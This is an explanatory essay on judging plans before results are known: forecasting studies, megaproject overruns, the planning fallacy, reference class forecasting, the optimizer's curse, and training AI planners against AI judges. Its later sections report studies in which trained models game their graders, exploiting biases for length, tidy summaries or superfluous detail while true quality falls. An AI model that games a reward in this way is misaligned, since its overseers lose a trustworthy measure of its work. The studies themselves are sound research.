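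A company also has to choose its model before it knows which one will do best. In the second set of projects, GPT-5 with more reasoning effort scored about 0.69 and Gemini about 0.63. In the first set, the models' average correlation was only 0.51, and Anthropic's models, which did well on most other tests, were near the bottom. It may therefore be sensible to use several good models in case one is a poor choice, even if their combined average rarely beats the best single model.

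### Fundraising and lasting success

The Kickstarter campaigns ended within a month of the predictions. A successful campaign shows that people will pay for a product after reading about it, often before the company can make it in quantity. The company may still fail to deliver the product, make a profit or survive for three years.

A judge could predict how much the filter company would raise for its $40 filter on Kickstarter without knowing whether the membrane clogs in hard water. Most backers wouldn't know either, and they would pay before anyone found out. An exciting but impossible product might even raise more than a modest one that works. The judge is predicting how readers will respond to a description, and language models' training is unusually relevant to that task.

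A strategy's success also depends on how other people respond. A competitor might cut its price after the filter goes on sale, or a supplier might demand more money once the company depends on it. These responses had little time to affect a campaign that was about to end. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that longer horizons, competitors' reactions and a company's ability to carry out its plans remain untested. Their results are good evidence that AI can help sort many product proposals, but weak evidence that it can choose a five-year strategy.

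### Founders and their plans

A venture's results also depend on who runs it. In Nigeria, men did better than women among the non-winners, and older applicants did better than younger ones, as did people who scored well on the reasoning test. Women may have had more trouble borrowing money or finding customers, so the gap between men and women is a poor reason to prefer plans by men. The judges couldn't see the applicants' age or sex, but McKenzie and Sansone found that their statistical models beat the judges even when the models left out age and sex.

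A venture's results depend partly on what its founders do after the plan is judged, such as whether they change the plan or hire well. If differences between plans explained only 10% of the variation in results, a judge who assessed every plan perfectly would have a predictive validity of about 0.32, and would pick the more successful of two ventures only about 60% of the time. The judges in Nigeria may have been poor at assessing plans, or the plans may have had little effect on results, and their scores don't show which.

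To separate the effect of the plan from that of the founder, experimenters would need to give the same plan to several founders or assign plans at random. Si and colleagues randomly assigned research ideas, but few entrepreneurs would spend three years on a stranger's business plan. The MIT summaries contained little information about the founders, so the mentors were mostly judging ideas, although talented founders may also have better ideas.

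### Changes tested by online experiment

Companies can avoid this problem by testing website changes in randomised trials, in which the same team shows the new version to some visitors and the old version to the rest.

In online experiments, most changes that people expect to help don't. Ronny Kohavi led Microsoft's work on these experiments. His 2009 paper with Thomas Crook and Roger Longbotham, *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were designed to improve. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote that roughly another third made no difference and the rest did harm. At Google and Bing, where teams had already made many of the obvious improvements, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

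The figures measure how often approval was justified, because somebody had already chosen to build and test these ideas. The rejected ideas might have succeeded even less often, so a company would also have to test some of them to find out whether its judges chose well.

In 2012, a Bing employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited for more than six months until an engineer noticed that it needed only a few days of work and tested it. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The managers' forecast was poor, but it was easy to correct because the test took so little work. One example can't show how often managers overlook good ideas, and most online experiments last only days or weeks, so they can miss harm that appears later.

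## How well engineering projects are judged before construction

A company that builds a factory has usually spent most of the money before it learns whether the project worked, but it can check many of the parts beforehand.

Suppose the filter company's pilot line includes a steel pressure vessel, a closed tank that pushes water through the membrane. An engineer can judge from the drawings whether the tank will hold. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. At a pressure of 1 megapascal (about ten times that of the atmosphere), the stress in a tank with a 500 mm radius and a 5 mm wall is 100 megapascals. Common stainless steels start to deform permanently at around 200 megapascals, so the tank could take roughly twice the pressure.

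The formula doesn't work where pipes join the wall, so engineers use a computer simulation that divides the steel there into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Published standards limit the stress they may allow and specify how they must inspect the welds. Through these standards, a judge can use what others learned from tanks that burst. Before delivery, the manufacturer fills the finished tank with water and raises the pressure above its working level. If the tank holds, the judge knows it can withstand its working pressure months before the line makes any membrane.

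It is much harder to judge whether the line will be finished on time and whether the company will use it. The finish date depends on suppliers, inspectors and the laboratory's progress with the membrane, and how much the company uses the line depends on how many filters shoppers buy. Engineers can't test these things on a bench, so a line whose parts all pass their tests may still open a year late or stand idle.

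### How often large projects go to plan

For more than two decades, Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on how large projects turn out. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the promised benefits. The database then held more than 16,000 projects, according to Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). It has since grown to more than 22,000, and the share that met all three targets is still about 0.5%, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

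Meeting three targets is harder than meeting one. If projects had an even chance of meeting each target, and the three were independent, 12.5% would meet them all. The 0.5% is still far lower, but it counts a project that finished a week late as a failure along with one that finished ten years late. The size of the overruns is more useful to a judge. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) gives figures for 25 types of project, after inflation, including these:

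| Type of project | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 51% | 16% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

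Overruns vary widely around these averages. Most IT projects stayed within budget, so the other 41% must have overrun by an average of at least 178% to produce the overall figure of 73%. For a different sample of dams, *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives an average overrun of 96% but a median of only 32%. A judge who expects the typical overrun will usually be about right but will occasionally underestimate it by a wide margin.

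Solar farms probably do well because crews install the same factory-made panels thousands of times. The Olympic Games take place every four years, but a new organisation in a new city runs each one. *Do projects learn across space and time?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2026) found no sustained improvement in the Games' cost overruns between 1960 and 2024. The filter company could make its forecast more reliable by buying standard machines that other firms have installed many times.

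Forecasts of a project's use can be less accurate than forecasts of its cost. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that rail lines carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast, though half the road forecasts were off by more than 20% in either direction.

### Doubts about the sample

The main criticism of these figures is that the projects aren't a random sample. An early version of the data covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the researchers used projects they could get data on. Scandals attract auditors, who publish figures, so the sample may contain too many bad projects. It could also contain too many good ones, since well-run organisations keep better records.

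*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found that projects in the Netherlands were as likely to come in under budget as over it. In Flyvbjerg's larger database, 71% of rail projects and 58% of road projects went over budget, both below the nine out of ten he has often given for large infrastructure projects.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate researchers start from. Early estimates tend to leave things out, so a project looks worse against its first public estimate than against the budget at the time of the final decision. The data also include few projects of some types. According to *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), which uses data from the same research programme, results become less reliable when researchers split the sample by type, region and period.

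Others object to judging projects by their budgets at all. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites critics who want to measure benefits over a much longer period. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost more than 14 times its original estimate, but few people would now call it a failure. The objection is reasonable, but budgets still matter when an overrun would leave a company without the money to finish.

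### Optimism or deliberate understatement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost despite knowing that similar ones overran. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they argued that planners think through the steps of their own project and neglect the record of others like it. They added that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

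Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

Although the students were poor at predicting when they would finish their theses, their predictions were good for ranking who would finish earlier. The predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77. If both followed bell curves, someone who compared two students' predictions would correctly pick the earlier finisher about 78% of the time.

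Raymond Arnold's puzzle exercise left open whether a separate judge would forecast better than the planner. Buehler and colleagues tested this with a computer assignment. Students predicted that they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Other students saw those predictions along with the first group's plans, past record or both, and predicted that the first group would take 8.5 days. These observers were too pessimistic by about as much as the first group was too optimistic, and their forecasts were no more accurate. An independent judge may therefore correct a planner's optimism without being better at telling which projects will finish late.

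The students had little to gain by misleading anyone, but a city that wants money for a railway has more. Flyvbjerg's rival explanation is that promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. A city that gives an honest estimate may lose the money to a city that gives a misleading one.

Flyvbjerg's evidence is that errors in cost forecasts mostly go in the same direction and that the forecasts didn't improve over 70 years, whereas honest technical mistakes should average out or shrink as methods improve. This is a good argument against blaming poor data, but it doesn't distinguish lying from optimism, which can also last for decades. Interviews in which project managers described the pressure to make their plans look good are better evidence of deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg thinks both causes contribute, and that deliberate understatement matters more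 where political pressure is high.

The difference matters to a judge because an honest but optimistic planner will welcome better data, while a planner who wants approval will look for ways around it, such as choosing flattering comparisons or leaving out an unfavorable test result. The judge then has to collect the evidence herself. Flyvbjerg recommends independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts. An AI system that is rewarded when a judge approves its plan has the same incentive as the city, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

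### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum, and each member estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He replied that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known this history when he made his first estimate but hadn't used it.

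In reference class forecasting, a planner or judge uses the record of similar finished projects to adjust a new project's estimate. She first chooses these projects, called the reference class. The class must be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. She then finds how far each project exceeded its estimate and ranks the results. From this ranking, she works out how much to add to the new estimate to be as certain as she wants that the project will stay within it.

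Suppose she finds 30 comparable pilot lines. Half of them overran by 25% or less, and 80% overran by 60% or less. If the engineers estimate that the new line will cost $400,000, she should budget $500,000 for an even chance of staying within budget, or $640,000 for an 80% chance.

Kahneman and Tversky's original version of reference class forecasting gives more weight to a project's particular features than Flyvbjerg's does. Suppose comparable lines took ten months on average, and an engineer judges that this one will be among the fast ones and take six. If such judgments had a correlation of 0.5 with past results, the forecast should be eight months, halfway between the average and her estimate. If they had no correlation, it should stay at ten. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition to the cost estimate only if there is evidence that this team estimates costs better than the teams in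 the reference class did.

Correcting cost estimates for past overruns can change which plan looks best if the plans belong to different classes of project. In Flyvbjerg's 2006 figures, a rail estimate needs 57% added for an 80% chance of staying within budget, and a road estimate needs 32%. A £100 million estimate for a railway then rises to £157 million and a £115 million estimate for a road rises to about £152 million, so the road now looks cheaper. But adding 57% to the estimates for two railways leaves them in the same order, so the correction can't help a judge choose between them.

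### The Edinburgh tram

According to Flyvbjerg, these figures were first used in practice in October 2004, when Ove Arup reviewed the Edinburgh Tram Line 2 plan for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. A reference class of 46 rail projects implied that the budget should be £357 million (40% above the base cost) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (57% above) for an 80% chance.

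The city later changed the route, so nobody can compare those forecasts directly with the final cost:

| | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter's estimate, 2004 | Line 2 | £320 million |
| Corrected estimate, 80% certainty | Line 2 | £400 million |
| Promoter's estimate, 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | £498 million |
| Public inquiry's estimate of final cost | Airport to York Place only | £835.7 million |

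The shortened Edinburgh tram line opened in May 2014, almost three years late. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million, but the inquiry added borrowing costs and spending that the council had charged to other budgets, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Live breaking news Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today* (2023).

In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) describe how the tram's promoter reduced its allowance for optimism. In 2005, the promoter classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose official data came from three road projects. It then cut the allowance from 44% to 24% because staff were managing the 237 risks on their list, though nobody could know whether that would work until construction began. By 2006, it had dropped the separate allowance altogether.

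The promoter instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a project thousands of times with random delays and extra costs. It concluded from this that a 15% allowance gave a 90% chance of staying within budget. The official rail figures implied that the same certainty required an allowance of about 70%. The simulation's precise result gave false confidence because its inputs were mostly people's guesses about risk, rather than measurements like the steel properties used in the tank simulation.

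Outside review did not prevent the Edinburgh tram's cost from being underestimated. Scotland's transport agency said that an earlier 12% allowance looked optimistic, but the promoter replied that its contracts had moved risks to other companies. The promoter also claimed that its method was more cautious than the official one, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that it had allowed £51.6 million, while the official method would have given £72.6 million. The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany avoidable failures* reports that the inquiry concluded the promoter had underestimated the cost because it failed to follow the guidance on optimism. Either optimism or a wish for approval could explain these choices.

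Better use of the reference class would have shown that the money was likely to run out. Adding 57% to the 2007 base estimate of £449 million gives £705 million, far more than the £545 million available. The tram might still have seemed worth building, since the promoter expected benefits worth 1.77 times the costs. Raising the costs by 57% reduces that ratio to 1.13, which is slightly above break-even if the forecast of benefits was right.

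### How far to trust the correction

One tram project can't show how accurate the method is. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put its overrun at 52% after inflation, which is between the 40% that the 2004 rail figures gave for 50% certainty and the 57% they gave for 80% certainty. But they calculated this before the inquiry revised the cost upward, and the city got a shorter line than planned. Flyvbjerg also helped develop the official figures, so his assessment isn't independent. A better test would compare corrected and uncorrected forecasts with the final costs of many projects outside the reference class.

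Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined a larger and more recent set of rail projects and found that the allowance needed for 80% certainty of staying within budget was higher than in the 2004 figures. Planners who followed the 2004 figures therefore had a greater than 20% chance of going over budget. A generous allowance can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because contractors may spend whatever money is available.

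Buehler and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea with the computer assignment. Some students recalled when they usually finished such work and described how that could happen again. This almost eliminated their optimism, and 60% finished by the predicted date, compared with 29% of those who made ordinary predictions. But their average error was no smaller, and their predictions correlated no better with when they actually finished. Recalling the past without connecting it to the new assignment didn't significantly reduce the optimism.

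The method is weakest for projects with no close precedent, such as the new membrane. The judge could compare its pilot line with lines for existing membranes, which use similar machines but a proven material, or with lines for other new materials, which are similar in little besides their novelty. These classes could imply very different allowances, and a planner who wants approval will prefer the lower one. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of total costs, because unrelated projects may overrun by similar percentages. That gives the judge a starting point, but she can't use it to find out whether this membrane clogs in hard water. She would learn more from a laboratory test, or from approving the work one stage at a time.

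### Assuming that the plan has failed

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, is a way to find specific problems rather than correct the overall estimate. Before signing anything, the managing director would gather the engineers and salespeople and tell them to imagine that 18 months have passed and the filter has failed. Each person would spend a few minutes writing down why, and they would then take turns reading out their reasons. The planner would change the plan to address the most serious ones.

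Asking people to explain a failure makes it easier for them to voice doubts without seeming disloyal. A salesperson might finally mention that month fourteen is too late for the retail chains. However, the list of possible failures will never be complete, and the managing director can't learn from it how likely each one is.

There is little evidence that projects turn out better after a premortem. *Planning 101*, a LessWrong post that recommends a similar exercise, acknowledges that more data on such techniques would be useful. The thesis study is a rough comparison. Students who imagined everything going badly predicted later and less biased dates, but their average error was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for their ordinary predictions. A premortem might do more, because those students only changed their forecasts, while a planner can use the answers to change the plan.

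## What happens when judges' scores select or train plans

An AI system can write a hundred filter plans in an afternoon, far more than a company could put through a premortem. The managing director could have a judge score them all and carry out the highest-scoring one. A developer could also use the scores as rewards to train the planner to write plans that score well. Training exploits the judge's weaknesses much more than selection does.

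### Choosing from many plans

If scores and plan quality are jointly normal with correlation r, a plan that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. With r = 0.3, a plan that scores 2 standard deviations above average is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations better than the average plan.

The winner has the highest of N scores, so its expected quality is r times the average highest value in N random draws from a standard bell curve. That highest value grows slowly as N rises:

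| Number of plans | Winner's average score | Winner's expected quality, r = 0.3 | Winner's expected quality, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Even a weak judge is useful for choosing among plans. If its scores correlate with plan quality at r = 0.3, the highest-scoring of 100 plans is on average 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in quality, which is better than about 77% of plans. This improvement takes very little effort if an AI system both writes and scores the plans.

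Giving a weak judge more plans to choose from does little to make up for its weakness. The weak judge would need more than 3,000 plans to do as well as the strong judge does with ten.

### Why the winner disappoints

The winning plan's score also tends to overstate its quality. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the judge overestimated it, and the winner has usually benefited from both.

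Suppose the company's 100 plans are worth $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The judge's estimates are right on average, but her errors also have a standard deviation of $1 million, which makes r about 0.71. On average, she will estimate that the plan she rates highest is worth about $4.5 million, when it is really worth about $2.8 million. Choosing that plan gains the company about $1.8 million over picking one at random, but the plan is also worth about $1.8 million less than she estimated.

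Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the gaps between the options' true values grow. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made it shrink too quickly. The corrected disappointment is 0.54 if each option is worth 1 more than the next, and 0.21 if each is worth 2 more. The chance of picking the best option is 33% when the options are equal, 73% when the gaps are 1, and 92% when the gaps are 2.

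So the disappointment is greatest when all three plans are equally good and it makes no difference which one the company picks. The company can still lose money, because the inflated estimate may persuade the managing director to fund a plan when she should have funded none.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the average before using it. In the example of the 100 plans, the errors vary as much as the true values do, so the judge should halve the distance between each estimate and the $1 million average. An estimate of $4.5 million becomes about $2.8 million. If she is equally uncertain about every plan, this doesn't change which one comes first.

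Shrinking a judge's estimates toward the average can change the ranking of plans if she knows some plans better than others. Suppose plans are worth $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. She estimates that a bold plan is worth $4 million and a cautious plan $2 million, and the standard deviation of her error is $2 million for the bold plan and $0.5 million for the cautious one. She should keep only a fifth of the bold plan's lead over the average, which lowers its estimate to $1.6 million, but four-fifths of the cautious plan's lead, which lowers its estimate to $1.8 million. A company that uses the unadjusted estimates will tend to choose the plans its judge understands least.

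Some of the cost overruns on large projects may have the same cause. If a city compares several honest estimates and builds whichever project looks cheapest for what it offers, that project will overrun on average, even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. (This is unlikely to explain an average overrun of 120%, as in nuclear power.)

### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Many tests of AI judges report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. If scores and quality are jointly normal and the two plans are chosen at random, the conversion is:

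accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin(r) is an angle in radians. The difference between the two plans' scores has the same correlation, r, with the difference in their quality, and the judge picks correctly whenever both differences have the same sign. The formula gives 50% when r is 0 and 100% when r is 1.

The system that Wen and colleagues trained to compare research methods was right on 64.4% of the pairs that experts also judged, and on 77% of the larger test. These accuracies correspond to an r of about 0.44 and 0.75. The highest-scoring of 100 plans would be 1.1 standard deviations above average in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

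Both conversions are rough. The smaller test had only 45 pairs, so the true accuracy could be from about 50% to 77%, which corresponds to an r between 0 and 0.75. The pairs also came from published papers. If the methods in those pairs differ more than two random plans would, the accuracy overstates how well the judge would choose among plans.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the plans differ from each other. A hundred plans from one AI system may be small variations on a single idea. If so, a winner 1.76 standard deviations above average may be worth only slightly more in dollars than the rest.

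The formula also assumes that the judge is as good at comparing excellent plans as at comparing ordinary ones. Suppose a judge can always tell whether a plan is above or below average, but nothing more. She can only pick at random from the better half, so her choice averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, whether she has ten plans or a thousand. But because her scores have a correlation of about 0.80 with quality, the formula predicts that her choice from 100 plans will be 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues similarly that the results of training a language model depend on how accurate the reward is among the best responses, not on its overall accuracy.

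Rare mistakes can do more damage. Imagine a judge with r = 0.7 who gives the top score to any plan with an impressive statistical appendix, whatever the rest of it is like. One plan in a hundred has such an appendix, and these plans are of average quality. The table compares the winner's expected quality with and without this weakness:

| Number of plans | Chance that at least one has the appendix | Expected quality without the weakness | Expected quality with it |
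|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.27 | 0.00 |

This judge does best with few plans, and with a thousand she does no better than chance. A company that tested her on 50 plans beforehand would probably miss the problem, because 61% of such tests would include no plan with the appendix.

### Training against a judge

Selection can favor a feature that sways the judge, such as an appendix, only if a plan happens to include it, but training can teach the planner to produce it. In the method most of these projects use, the planner writes a group of plans for the same goal, the judge scores them, and training makes whatever the higher-scoring plans had in common more likely. After hundreds of these steps, the planner's plans differ from those used to measure the judge's accuracy. If the planner has learned what sways the judge, r will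 be lower for the new plans.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. When the scores are used once to select a plan, both bias and noise can lead to the wrong choice. Over a long training run, the noise mostly averages out because it doesn't consistently favour any way of writing. A bias towards long answers raises their scores every time, so the planner can learn to exploit it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adds that optimisation favours cases where the judge's score doesn't match performance on the task, because the score is easiest to raise there.

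In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge that graded each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but after about 240 steps the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

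The model was probably learning what the cheap judge rewards, since that judge's scores rose while the other's fell. If one judge were simply stricter by a constant amount, their scores would have moved in the same direction. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which earns credit for being "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

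Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each step, so that no trick earns credit every time. In the science run, this raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training from 50% to 57%. However, ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it then would have helped more than the remedy.

A stronger judge also gives less undeserved credit during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and with a strong one, and checked the results against a panel of three leading models. They measured the share of rubric items newly credited to a model that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

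Both judges mistakenly gave credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. For example, if a rubric for the filter plan required tests in hard and soft water, a judge might give credit to a plan that tested only soft water.

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would miss whatever the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong AI judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

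Rewriting a judge's instructions does not always improve it. Over four rounds, Wahi clarified definitions and added stricter rules for a judge of code quality, but the rate at which it matched the reference scores never rose above the initial 46%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the match rate to 52%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions against generalising from this one case and notes that people had labelled only 15 of the 54 code directories. A model calibrated to human scores had labelled the rest.

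Most of this evidence comes from answers to questions, and the "true" quality was always another AI judge's opinion. Plans may be more vulnerable than answers, because even a strong judge has less to check them against.

### Research planners trained on hidden rubrics

Goel and colleagues ran the most relevant test, since they trained a model to write research plans. They began with 6,872 published machine-learning papers. A language model read each one and extracted a research goal, a rubric of what a good plan for that goal must include, and a short version of the paper's solution. A second model cut the rubric to ten items. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Some of its rubric items repeated requirements in the goal, such as making the process fully automatic. Others came from what the paper's researchers had done, such as having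 the model learn about a tool by trial and error.

The planner received only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the original model, also received the rubric and the paper's solution. For each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including whether it was specific, justified and free of overlooked flaws. An item counted only if the plan broke none of them. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus a penalty if the plan was too long. Goel and colleagues added the length limit after early versions of the planner learned to write longer and longer plans, which covered more items and benefited from the grader's bias towards length.

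Experts then compared plans from the trained and original models, and preferred the trained model's in 70% of individual verdicts. (The paper's abstract describes this as 70% of goals.) On a scale of 1 to 10, the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. Although this is a much higher win rate than 70%, three experts who each independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model would agree about as often and favour it by a similar margin. The experts' verdicts are good evidence that the trained model's plans were more appealing on average, but little evidence that experts could agree on which particular plans were better.

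Training on a grader's scores also worked better than imitation. When Goel and colleagues taught a smaller model to copy the papers' solutions, the share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12% to 3%, according to Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model they used to check progress. Training the same model on scores from a copy of itself raised the share to 22%, so the scores were useful even though the grader was no more capable than the planner. With a larger grader model and other changes to the training, the share reached 30%.

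### Signs of over-optimisation

The trained planner also learned one of its grader's weaknesses. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less so. The experts agreed with Claude, preferring the trained model's plans only 36.4% of the time for feasibility and 43.7% of the time for how clear they were to carry out. This could be a serious fault for a company, which might run out of money on a filter plan that looks more thorough because it includes three unnecessary laboratory studies.

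After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall score kept rising, but Claude's stopped rising with it. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's score. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never saw plans produced after the two scores diverged.

That choice depended on Claude's scores, but Claude did not reliably predict which plans experts preferred. It agreed with the majority of experts on only 50% of pairs of plans, while GPT-5 agreed on 75%. A jury of three models agreed with the experts 69% of the time, but a judge could have done about as well by always choosing the trained model's plan. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.297 for the jury, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is better than chance but too low to rely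 on the jury's verdict about a single plan.

A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to check it. Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do this instead, which would be slow and expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper warning sign. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score. It can show when a model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are the right ones.

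And nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' preference remains untested.

### How much the planner could earn by paraphrasing

The planner may have earned some of its reward without planning, because some rubric items could be inferred from the question. Among the collections Wang and colleagues checked for such items, Goel and colleagues' had the highest shares, at 31% for machine learning and 34% for other sciences, compared with 3.7% in *PaperGym*.

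These items have some value, because a plan should do what the goal asks. Experts preferred the trained model's plans on this criterion in 77% of comparisons, its best result on any criterion. But the items make a rising score weaker evidence that the planner has learned to solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues trained one model on their own data and another on an older collection, RubricHub, in which 17% of the items could be inferred. For each goal, an AI judge chose the best of three plans, one from each trained model and one from the untrained model. It chose the plan from the model trained on the new data 58% of the time and the plan from the model trained on RubricHub 28% of the time. Less leakage in the new data may explain the difference, but the collections also differed in other ways, such as how much their rubrics focused on experiments. Wang and colleagues didn't test the plans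 with human experts or carry them out either.

### Whether the hidden rubric makes judging easier

Goel and colleagues' results support their argument that the rubric makes judging a plan easier than writing one, but only for problems that have already been solved. The grader relies on a rubric that took researchers months of experiments to produce, and there is no finished project to supply one for the new membrane.

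In one test, Goel and colleagues removed the paper-specific items from the rubric and had the larger grader use only the general guidelines. Training this way raised the share of Claude-checked items that the smaller model satisfied from 12% to 21%, compared with 30% after full training. So about half of the improvement didn't depend on the paper-specific items. The grader may still have seen the paper's solution, in which case less than half of the improvement came from judging without inside knowledge.

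The planner, unlike the judge, may be able to apply what it learned to problems that nobody has solved. Goel and colleagues trained a model only on medical papers, and it also improved on machine-learning goals, by about 15% according to a jury of AI judges. It had apparently learned general habits, such as being specific and checking for other explanations. A planner trained on thousands of finished studies might therefore write a better plan for the filter company, even though no rubric exists for the filter.

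The managing director would still have to decide whether to spend $1.5 million on it. She could draw up a rubric from the company's earlier products, with questions about when retailers fill their shelves and how long a safety certificate takes. The rubric would cover hard water only if a membrane in an earlier product had clogged.

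## Supervising planners by outcomes

Outcome-based supervision ties the planner's reward to the measured result, which can reflect problems that a rubric leaves out. If the new membrane clogs in hard water, customers will return their filters and profits will fall, whether or not anyone included hard water in the rubric.

The AI system would run the whole filter project, ordering polymers, booking technicians and negotiating with retail chains. In month eighteen, an accountant would work out the profit. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning compares that profit with the average from earlier projects. Training then makes every choice the planner made slightly more likely if the profit is above average, and slightly less likely if it is below.

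The main advantage is that nobody has to forecast how well a plan will work. The accountant doesn't need to understand polymers, and an impressive statistical appendix doesn't increase the planner's reward, because shoppers never read it. A supervisor could train a planner far more capable than she is, provided she can measure what it achieves.

### How many results it takes

Results also depend on luck, so a planner needs many of them to learn what works. Suppose it could launch products in either of two ways, with chances of success p₁ and p₂. To tell which is better, an experimenter needs about this many runs of each:

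n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common standards for experiments. If the approaches were equally good, she would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time (5% significance), and if they differed by the stated amount, she would detect it 80% of the time (80% power).

The table applies this to projects that last 18 months and put $1.5 million at risk:

| Chances of success | Runs of each approach | Time if run one after another | Money at risk if run all at once |
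|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | about 390 | 1,170 years | $1.17 billion |
| 40% and 20% | about 80 | 240 years | $240 million |

Running every project at once cuts the wait to 18 months, but no filter company has the 780 laboratories this would require. The filters would also compete for the same shelf space, so one project's success would lower the others' chances.

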